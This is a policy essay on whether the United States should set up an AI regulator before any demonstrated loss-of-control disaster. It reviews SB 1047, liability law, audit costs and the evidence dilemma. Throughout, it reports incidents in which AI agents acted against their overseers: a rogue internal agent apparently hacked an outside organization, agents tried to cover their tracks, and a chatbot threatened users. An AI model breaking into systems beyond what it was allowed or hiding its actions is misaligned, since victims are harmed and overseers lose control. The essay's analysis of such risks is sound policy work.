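Martin Casado, who invests in AI infrastructure at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing policies for computer systems only once they understand AI's marginal risk. He pointed out that AI systems are computer systems, which governments have spent decades working out how to govern.

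He gave examples on both sides. The internet brought worms and made the countries that relied most on computers the most vulnerable, which justified a new approach to security. But attempts to force backdoors into phones and encryption failed, and he thought they might even have weakened security. He also recalled two warnings about AI that came to little. Many people said that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been in use for years. Others predicted that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of it.

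"Marginal risk" ordinarily means the risk a technology adds to what was already possible without it. Loss of control is a marginal risk in that sense, because without AI there is no AI system to lose control of, and the only question is how large the risk is. Casado defines the term more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a basic shift in policy. A sceptic can say that the July breach doesn't meet this definition, since people were breaking into servers long before. An advocate can answer that the law deters human hackers by threatening to punish them, which doesn't deter an AI agent, so the threat would have to deter the company instead.

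Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof favours action on dangers that have happened before and are easy to measure. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights helped engineers to discount warnings before the flight that destroyed it. They also complain that companies hold much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

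Casper and colleagues think that the first rules should make it easier to find and study risks. That means process regulation, such as duties to document, test and report. Casado would presumably worry that even these duties would burden small developers, but his argument is most convincing against rules on what companies may build.

### California's fight over SB 1047

California debated this question in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. An early version would also have created a state office for frontier models, but legislators dropped the office before the final vote.

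Some of the most effective opposition came from Democrats. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, and several other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In their letter, quoted by Casper and colleagues, the members said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, criticized the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks," and worried about American competitiveness. Casado also campaigned against the bill. He later acknowledged at a conference that he had an obvious bias as an investor. According to Fortune (2024), he said, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," and added that in this case he had driven it.

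Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. People often cite his veto message as an argument for waiting because he wrote that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science." But he also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. One of his main objections was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous.

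A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime, but unlike SB 1047, the 2025 law doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or to undergo audits. So Newsom accepted disclosure rules on roughly the same evidence he had found insufficient for stronger controls. Some academic critics of SB 1047's approach had made a similar argument, writing that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence, though they didn't say what standard lighter policies should meet.

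Casper and colleagues print a line from the Lofgren letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, with the subjects blanked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. Industries have often asked for more research to delay regulation, but people also ask for it when they need it, so the resemblance, though striking, is weak evidence against the letter.

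### Existing law already applies

Asianet Newsable reports that Jay Clayton, four days before Trump named him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that consumer-protection and product-liability law, the Justice Department and other agencies could already address harm from AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also prefer liability to new rules.

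A liability rule makes the company pay for whatever harm occurs, so officials don't have to guess which danger will matter. The company knows its own systems best and can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. If the danger never appears, the rule costs almost nothing.

Some critics of the industry also argue that existing law applies to AI companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, notes in *Slippery slop* that several judges have let lawsuits against the companies proceed, and she wants enforcers to hold executives accountable for the July hack. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, goes further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), describing a regulator just for AI as one of several ways the companies are trying to escape ordinary law. Khan, however, also thinks Congress has to act, and she suggests mandatory testing and independent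 supervision.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers an agent that nobody told to break in. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the builder of a model or the business using it would be to blame. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable. His warning may be too pessimistic about civil suits. Hugging Face could presumably argue that OpenAI was negligent, and the warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed from May onward would support that argument.

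Several members of Congress evidently think liability is a good tool and that current law provides too little of it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Other senators want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

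Better liability rules would still leave two problems. First, a company can only pay what it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little extra to discourage a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no courts to hear a case. Second, victims can't sue over harm they don't know about. Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to look and to tell them.

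### A body built too early guards against the wrong threat

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a historian of hacking compares the July breach to the Morris worm. In November 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to have one another's phone numbers improvised a defence. Five days later, officials and researchers met and agreed that somebody needed to be in charge, which led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

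The article argues that accidents reveal what kind of institution a country needs. If officials had designed a computer security agency in 1980, they would probably have protected individual government mainframes and missed the need for a team that could coordinate strangers across a network. The article warns that lawmakers who respond to the July breach by banning categories of experiments risk a "legislative hangover" that slows progress without making anyone safer.

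California offers some evidence that rules written before a risk is demonstrated can miss the incidents that later occur. Its 2025 law covers loss of control, but legislators wrote it with larger disasters in mind, and the July breach, the most important incident so far, probably fell below its reporting threshold.

On the other hand, lawmakers can fix the mistake with an amendment. CERT was not a regulator. It began with four part-time workers and had no power over anyone, so it is a precedent for naming an office and giving it a little money. The article recommends that the United States build this kind of capacity now, and acknowledges that the work cannot take most of two decades, as it did after 1988.

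Agencies are hard to undo mainly when Congress establishes them by statute. CAISI has had the opposite problem. One administration created it, and the next renamed it twice and let its leaders leave. Congress could also give a new office an expiry date, though people who distrust agencies may reasonably doubt that Congress would let it expire.

### Delay hands the lead to China

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (announcement reproduced in Townhall, 2026). Clayton said that falling behind would increase the risks from adversaries, and that being first would make the country better able to deal with them. Lofgren and her colleagues had a milder version of this worry in 2024.

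One argument for waiting is that a regulator would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than anything the regulator prevented. How much regulation slows useful work is an empirical question. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to file security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public, although those rules mostly concern content.

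The third step is persuasive about misuse but less so about loss of control. A hostile government with the best AI could use it for spying or war, but a system that nobody controls doesn't serve the country that built it. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, told NBC that uncontrollable systems pose risks whichever nation develops them first, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026).

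A defender of the administration can answer that the country in the lead has time to work on safety, while a country that is behind will cut corners. This is a good reply, and probably what Clayton means, but it works only if the leader uses its time that way. American companies are racing one another as well as China, so it is not obvious that they would unless someone required it.

In both of Clayton's own comparisons, the government worked through a regulator. He told CNBC that it had promoted aviation and safety together, and had promoted investment and investor protection together when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission.

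### What the sceptics have said since July

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position the most openly. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

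They now think policies to prevent such incidents are urgently needed. They want policymakers to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies govern themselves. They also single out offensive hacking as an urgent risk because agents can do it autonomously, which comes close to the proof of marginal risk that Casado asked for.

Some advocates of waiting still do not accept that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem, and they think the events of 2026 support their view that dangers emerge gradually. The agents misbehaved, and people found out, while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. That is a fair reading of the outcome, but the way people found out is less reassuring, since the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

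Some skeptics have not changed their minds. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is impressed by what AI can do, but in September he still called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* and likened it to an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor also used aliens as a comparison in 2024. The comparison has become less convincing, because several companies are trying to build more capable agents and have already lost track of some.

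Clayton's position shifted within weeks. On September 30 he was content with existing law. On October 17, after the visa applications came to light, he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Product-liability law does not give the government such reports, so someone would have to create a duty to file them, and some office would have to read them.

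## Would an early regulator slow useful AI?

How much a regulator would slow American developers depends on what it does. Regulation can slow a technology in four main ways:

- Companies spend money and staff time on complying that they would otherwise spend on research or products.
- Companies have to wait for permission before they release something.
- Companies and investors don't know what future rules will be, so they put off projects.
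- Small firms can't afford the fixed costs, so they give up or never start.

Naming an office without giving it new powers could do little to slow useful AI except add to uncertainty about future rules. Companies might expect Congress to give the office powers later, and an investor might hesitate to fund a start-up that could one day fall under it. This effect is probably small in late 2026, because developers already have to plan for three state laws, several draft federal bills and the mandatory incident reports that a task force is considering.

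Opponents mostly worry about what the office would become, so it helps to know how much regulators with real powers have slowed other industries.

### French firms and European apps

French companies take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study how regulation affects invention. It counted patent applications among more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021). The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold. Firms there also responded much less when demand for their products grew, presumably because expanding would have brought the extra duties.

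The economists then fitted a model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a Cato Institute brief on the study, puts the loss at about 5.8% of innovation. That is equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profits and would cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Another version of the paper puts the loss at 5.4%. The drop just below the threshold is visible in the data, but the economy-wide figures depend on the model. Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules reduced only incremental innovation, and that firms in a more regulated economy tend to aim for bigger breakthroughs when they do innovate.

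The threshold effect hardly applies to the largest AI developers, which would not shrink to avoid an audit. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would place most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

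A challenger with $450 million in revenue might think harder about it, and so might a developer that trains models with just under 10^26 operations. Only a handful of models exceed that figure today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A compute threshold that Congress never updated would therefore cover more and more developers. The French study also attributes about four-fifths of the loss to firms innovating less, not to their staying small. AI rules could reduce innovation at any company, by an amount that depends on how burdensome they are.

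Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, seems to have had a bigger effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that half as many new apps entered in the quarters after it took effect. They estimate that in the long run GDPR cuts both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third. The losses included apps that people wanted, since the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The same economists surveyed 650 German app developers and concluded that GDPR had made development slower and more expensive.

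Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of GDPR from other changes in the Play Store at the time, and that it probably overstates the number of apps that GDPR drove out. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used American technology ventures as a comparison group for European ones. They found that the number of weekly venture deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States after GDPR took effect. This is a short-run change, and some of the missing deals may only have been delayed.

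GDPR applies to nearly everyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including hobbyists with one app. The June draft targets companies that build frontier models, and most companies that use AI would have no new duties under it, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). A mass exit like the one that followed GDPR is therefore very unlikely. GDPR is a better guide to what might happen if lawmakers regulated everyone who builds products with AI.

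### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop nuclear power?

Critics of safety regulation often point to nuclear power. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they completed none of those ordered between 1974 and the end of the century.

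The main complaint about the NRC is that it kept changing the rules. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that ever tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to redo finished work while interest piled up on their loans. More recently, the reactor company NuScale said it had spent about $500 million to get a small reactor design through the NRC's review.

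However, growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and borrowing became expensive. Reactor orders collapsed in the NRC's first year, too early for the new agency to be the main cause, although its predecessor had already begun to tighten the rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 paper in *Joule* that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the increase in reactor costs from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. The regulator may still be partly responsible for the soft costs, because stricter quality rules also require more supervisors.

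In 2012 the NRC approved construction of four reactors of the same design, two in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. The South Carolina utilities abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the increase in nuclear construction costs in the 1970s and 1980s, but much less of the industry's recent failures. Rules that changed partway through a ten-year construction project were especially damaging. Changing rules should do less damage in AI, because a developer can train a model in months and alter it afterwards without physical reconstruction.

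Waiting for approval would probably hurt an AI developer more than a utility. A reactor that opens six months late can still run for decades, but a frontier model released six months late may already have been overtaken by newer models. An agency that is blamed for accidents and gets little credit for approvals also has a reason to be slow. These are serious arguments against requiring a regulator's permission before every release, but they have little force against an office that only collects incident reports.

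### What frontier AI rules would cost

Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of what frontier AI rules cost the companies they cover. That goes for California's frontier law (SB 53), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the federal bills. The figures that people quote mostly concern other rules:

- In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system worth €170,000. Software that screens job applicants is an example of a high-risk system. The estimate is older than the code of practice and doesn't cover frontier models.
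- California's consultants estimated that a company would need 120 hours in the first year to carry out the risk assessments required by a state privacy rule. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* reports a test in which two AI models, asked to act as compliance officers, projected 400 to 580 hours. The think tank itself calls such cost estimates notoriously unreliable, and a chatbot's guess is not obviously better.
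- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

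*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the computing alone for METR's investigation of the July breach at $400,000, which gives a rough idea of what a real audit might cost. If a full audit cost ten times that and a developer needed two a year, the bill would be $8 million, or 1.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.16% for one with $5 billion. These are guesses, and they leave out the time of the developer's own engineers. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the largest companies could easily afford it, but the smallest ones covered would notice it.

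California legislators reduced the burden on developers by amending SB 53. The amendments gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue a simpler report and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That saves companies some paperwork, but the state may never hear about incidents that would serve as early warnings.

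### The industry's objections to audits

The most contested duty in the June draft was the audit. Large frontier developers would have to hire independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would check every six months whether a developer was following the law and had adequate safety measures, and CAISI's director could ask for extra audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

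NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, welcomed the draft overall but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime." It also worried that the data-sharing requirement could expose trade secrets and private records. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, called the draft credible and wanted to comment on its thresholds, auditing and reporting rules.

NetChoice (2026) gave more detailed objections when it testified in May against an Illinois bill with a similar duty. It argued that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to get a frontier safety audit, although there are no agreed standards for these audits and nobody certifies the auditors. The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, without saying whether a 0.1% chance was reasonable. NetChoice also argued that investors would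 avoid a state with such unclear rules and that smaller companies would suffer most.

The point about small companies is weak, because the audit duty applies only to large developers. The point about missing auditors is much stronger, because a shortage could delay companies even if the law never required anyone's approval. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the pseudonymous commentator amuse, compares the problem to bridge inspections in a city where only three firms qualify and an appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, is meant to limit this problem by requiring ongoing assessment by licensed auditors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending.

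NetChoice suggested that Illinois could commission a study of whether the necessary auditors and standards exist, and start the audits only once they do. A funded federal office could run that study and develop the standards before any company had to be audited.

Some developers don't object to an early regulator. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, and in September it backed independent audits at the federal level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). OpenAI can afford auditors more easily than smaller rivals can, so its support shows little about the burden on others.

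### Could a regulator speed AI up?

Supporters of federal rules often claim that a clear regulator would help the industry. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). TechNet, a group of tech executives, also wants clear national rules instead of conflicting state laws. NetChoice's complaint about investors and unclear rules supports the same conclusion if the federal rules are clearer.

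Naming an office would not remove any state law, though. Only Congress could do that, by preempting state laws, and preemption is getting less likely. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The conflict between state laws is also fairly small for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois copied much from one another, and OpenAI has published a single governance framework designed to fit all three. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but at most two of them are the California and New York frontier laws.

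A regulator might also reduce public hostility to AI. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Crowell & Moring report that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. In a letter published by Check My Ads, advocacy groups that opposed the June draft argued that protecting people from a new technology's harms earns the trust that lets the technology succeed.

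This seems plausible for a disaster that a regulator prevents. It is much less plausible for data centers, because much of the anger about them is over electricity bills and water, which an office responsible for loss of control would do nothing about.

Aviation is the usual example of regulation that helped an industry grow. Early airlines and manufacturers wanted federal rules, partly because crashes frightened customers, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. American airlines carried roughly 6,000 passengers in 1926 and 173,000 in 1929. Nobody can say how much the rules contributed, because Charles Lindbergh also flew the Atlantic in 1927, aircraft improved, and the government was paying airlines to carry mail. The comparison also fits some AI products better than others. Fear has not kept people from using chatbots the way it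 kept them from flying, but it may well keep companies from giving AI agents access to their systems. A trusted regulator could increase demand for those agents.

Drug approval is a more discouraging precedent. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in a 1973 study that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half afterward, and he blamed the law. Later economists found that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, though not by as much, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

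In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. The FDA kept its power to refuse drugs throughout, so a shortage of staff seems to have caused much of the earlier delay. CAISI, which has $10 million a year, would probably be slow for the same reason if Congress gave it the power to approve models without more money.

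## Does waiting produce the evidence that the waiting is for?

People who want to wait for a demonstration expect the government to know more in a year or two than it does now. It probably will, since researchers keep testing models and agents keep misbehaving. But a few companies hold much of the evidence on loss of control, and no federal law requires them to share it, so how much the government learns by waiting depends partly on what those companies decide to tell it.

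### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt rules that fail or do harm, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The previous edition warned more strongly against waiting, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage at length. Governor Newsom had requested the California report in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

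David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow." For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and by then drivers and manufacturers depended on them.

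The evidence dilemma is mostly about harm that occurs while a government waits. Collingridge worried more that a government's power to act can shrink even if nothing goes wrong. A few quiet years would not have reassured him if hospitals and banks had come to rely on AI agents in that time.

Governments have often overcome his dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of experience, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but rarely prevents control. Control has worked well where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as a new kind of factory that emits a known pollutant. It has also worked for nuclear power and aviation, where nobody can reliably calculate the risk of disaster. In those industries, a few competent organizations run the dangerous equipment, engineers build in several layers of protection, and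 operators learn about large failures by recording small ones.

Frontier AI resembles aviation in that only a handful of developers build the most capable models, but it does not yet have the layers of protection or the records that aviation has. The article's list of risks that governments have handled badly includes newly discovered ways of doing harm and technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities, and AI agents fit both descriptions well.

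So far, AI has become politically easier to control as evidence has come in, the opposite of what Collingridge expected. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. However, committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

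Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply correct and to keep looking for mistakes, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. When nobody knows what a mistake would cost to fix, he preferred options with low fixed costs. By that standard, a small office and a duty to report incidents are good early choices, because Congress could drop either without much loss. A licensing system is a worse choice, because companies and auditors would organize themselves around it, making it harder to drop. Genus and Stirling think he paid too little attention to institutions, and his advice does require someone to look for the mistakes.

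### How a demand for evidence can block the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a high evidence threshold can be circular. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI companies hold much of the evidence about how their systems behave. Until about 2020 they usually published their code and methods, but they have since become more secretive.
2. They choose what to disclose, and they have reasons to hold back. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff could use the document. Ford lost a famous case over the Pinto's fuel tank in which internal documents counted against it.
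3. Some harms leave no record, because they have not happened yet or because nobody can measure them in a laboratory.
4. The public evidence therefore understates some risks, and unprecedented ones most of all.
5. A government that demands strong evidence before it makes any rule will not make the rules that would bring the missing evidence out.
6. The evidence stays weak, and the next proposal fails for the same reason.

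An essay in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that if all goes well, nobody will ever have direct evidence of a catastrophe. It suggests that governments and companies should agree in advance which warning signs would trigger which restrictions.

The claim that public evidence *understates* the risk goes too far. Casper and colleagues support it partly by pointing to money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for Big Tech or taken its money. But a company can also gain by exaggerating how dangerous and powerful its product is, as Hiscott acknowledges. Hidden evidence may also be reassuring. For example, nearly all the old test runs that Anthropic searched contained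 no break-in at an outside organization. The argument needs only the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence would make the risk look larger or smaller.

The circularity also arises only if the government demands strong evidence for every new rule, including a disclosure rule. Casado came close to this when he asked lawmakers to keep to existing policy until they understood AI's marginal risk. Someone who demands strong evidence only before banning or delaying a model can support incident reports today without contradiction. The circularity argument is therefore a good reply to sceptics who demand strong evidence for every rule, but a weak reply to others.

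### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues propose to break the circle by treating substantive and process regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding the release of a model. Process regulation limits how developers go about their work, for example by making them document tests. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

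They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because such rules increase understanding and usually cost much less if they turn out to be mistaken.

For the same reason, they defend thresholds based on computing power, which critics rightly call a poor measure of danger. An error in a crude threshold can keep a useful product off the market if the threshold decides who may release a model, but if it only decides who must register with the government, an error means that some company fills in an unnecessary form.

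A process rule that takes effect before release is harder to distinguish from a substantive one. A useful test is whether the company can release its model once it has filed the required papers. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training. That requirement resembles process regulation, but deployment would generally depend on the developer's carrying out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, which makes the bill a substantive rule in practice.

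Casper and colleagues listed 15 objectives, all process rules, and scored seven jurisdictions on them in February 2025. The United States had fully met one and proposed two. The table groups the objectives by what they would reveal and updates the US position.

| What it would reveal | Objectives | US, February 2025 | US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone in government understands AI risks | A public institute that studies them | Yes | Yes, the renamed CAISI |
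| Which models exist | Register models; describe their basic features and intended uses; report computing resources | Federal proposals on registration and computing | No federal duty; California requires a public report on each new frontier model |
| What developers know about the risks and do about them | Internal risk assessments; outside assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; shutdown procedures | None | No federal duty; California requires a published safety framework; companies that signed the White House Accord have promised outside audits |
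| What went wrong, and who gets to know | Publish documentation; let courts compare it with that of other developers; protect whistleblowers; report incidents; label AI-generated content | None | No federal duty; California requires some incident reports, some whistleblower protection and watermarks |

The federal situation, then, has not really improved. The two proposals were part of a Commerce Department plan that followed from an order by President Biden, which Trump revoked. Trump's own order of June 2 invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The FRONTIER Act would fill several of the gaps by requiring model descriptions, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance noted when the sponsors proposed the bill.

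Most of the change has come from the states. Newsom signed California's disclosure law only a year after he vetoed an earlier bill, citing the need for evidence. This suggests that demands for evidence don't have to block process rules such as disclosure requirements.

### The other case for evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers argued in a 2024 article that scientific understanding should guide AI policy. The group included Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of AI risk estimates. The researchers wrote that if governments "pursue highly committal policy," the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues treated the article as part of the movement they were criticizing and found its proposals, such as a classification of risks and a blueprint for policy responses, too vague to act on.

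The same seventeen, joined by three people who had worked on the California report, published a longer and much more specific article in July 2025. They ask governments to make companies disclose more about their safety practices, to encourage testing before release, to monitor harm afterward and to protect outside researchers from legal trouble. They also warn that industries have used calls for evidence to excuse doing nothing, and cite Casper and colleagues in that discussion.

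By mid-2025 the two groups agreed on most of what a government should do first. Both thought that governments should make rules that produce evidence and that companies would not volunteer enough of it. They still differed on several points that matter for loss of control.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend in the California report that policymakers build their calculations around marginal risk. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculation, so a government that insists on measuring it may wait a long time.

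The 2025 article recommends that governments require disclosure but only "incentivize" testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require risk assessments by the company and by outsiders.

The most important difference concerns models that companies use only internally. Much of the 2025 article's advice is about testing models before release and monitoring them afterward. Casper and colleagues want developers to register frontier systems, including those they never deploy outside the company. The July breach came mostly from an internal model, so their list fit the breach better. Lawmakers have been slow to take this into account. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers only systems offered to others and leaves out incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.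 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Both groups count more than past harm as evidence. The California report includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, and notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. That example is of limited help here because physicists base the prediction on a well-tested theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint was that nobody has such a theory for loss of control.

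Casper and colleagues also accused the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the seventeen added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations. The acknowledgments in the 2025 article name many of these affiliations, including those of three of the five. They also list ties for other authors, among them a part-time Meta employee and a consultant to Nvidia.

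The original omission was a real fault in an article meant for policymakers, but it has little bearing on whether the argument is right. The 2025 article also recommends that governments require AI companies to disclose more, which would be strange if the aim were to benefit Meta.

### What a quiet year would tell us

An example with invented numbers shows why the case for waiting depends heavily on disclosure. Suppose that AI agents have an average of ten serious near misses a year, independently of one another, and that companies disclose 10% of them. The public would hear of one a year on average, and the chance of hearing of none in a given year would be e^-1, or about 0.37. If companies disclosed 90%, the public would hear of nine a year on average, and the chance of hearing of none would fall to e^-9, or about 0.0001.

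Suppose an official starts out thinking that there are either ten near misses a year or none, with equal probability, and then a year passes without any reports. At the low disclosure rate, the chance of a year without reports is 0.37 if there are ten near misses and 1 if there are none, so the official should now put the probability of ten at 0.37 / (1 + 0.37), or about 27%. At the high disclosure rate, that probability falls to about 0.01%.

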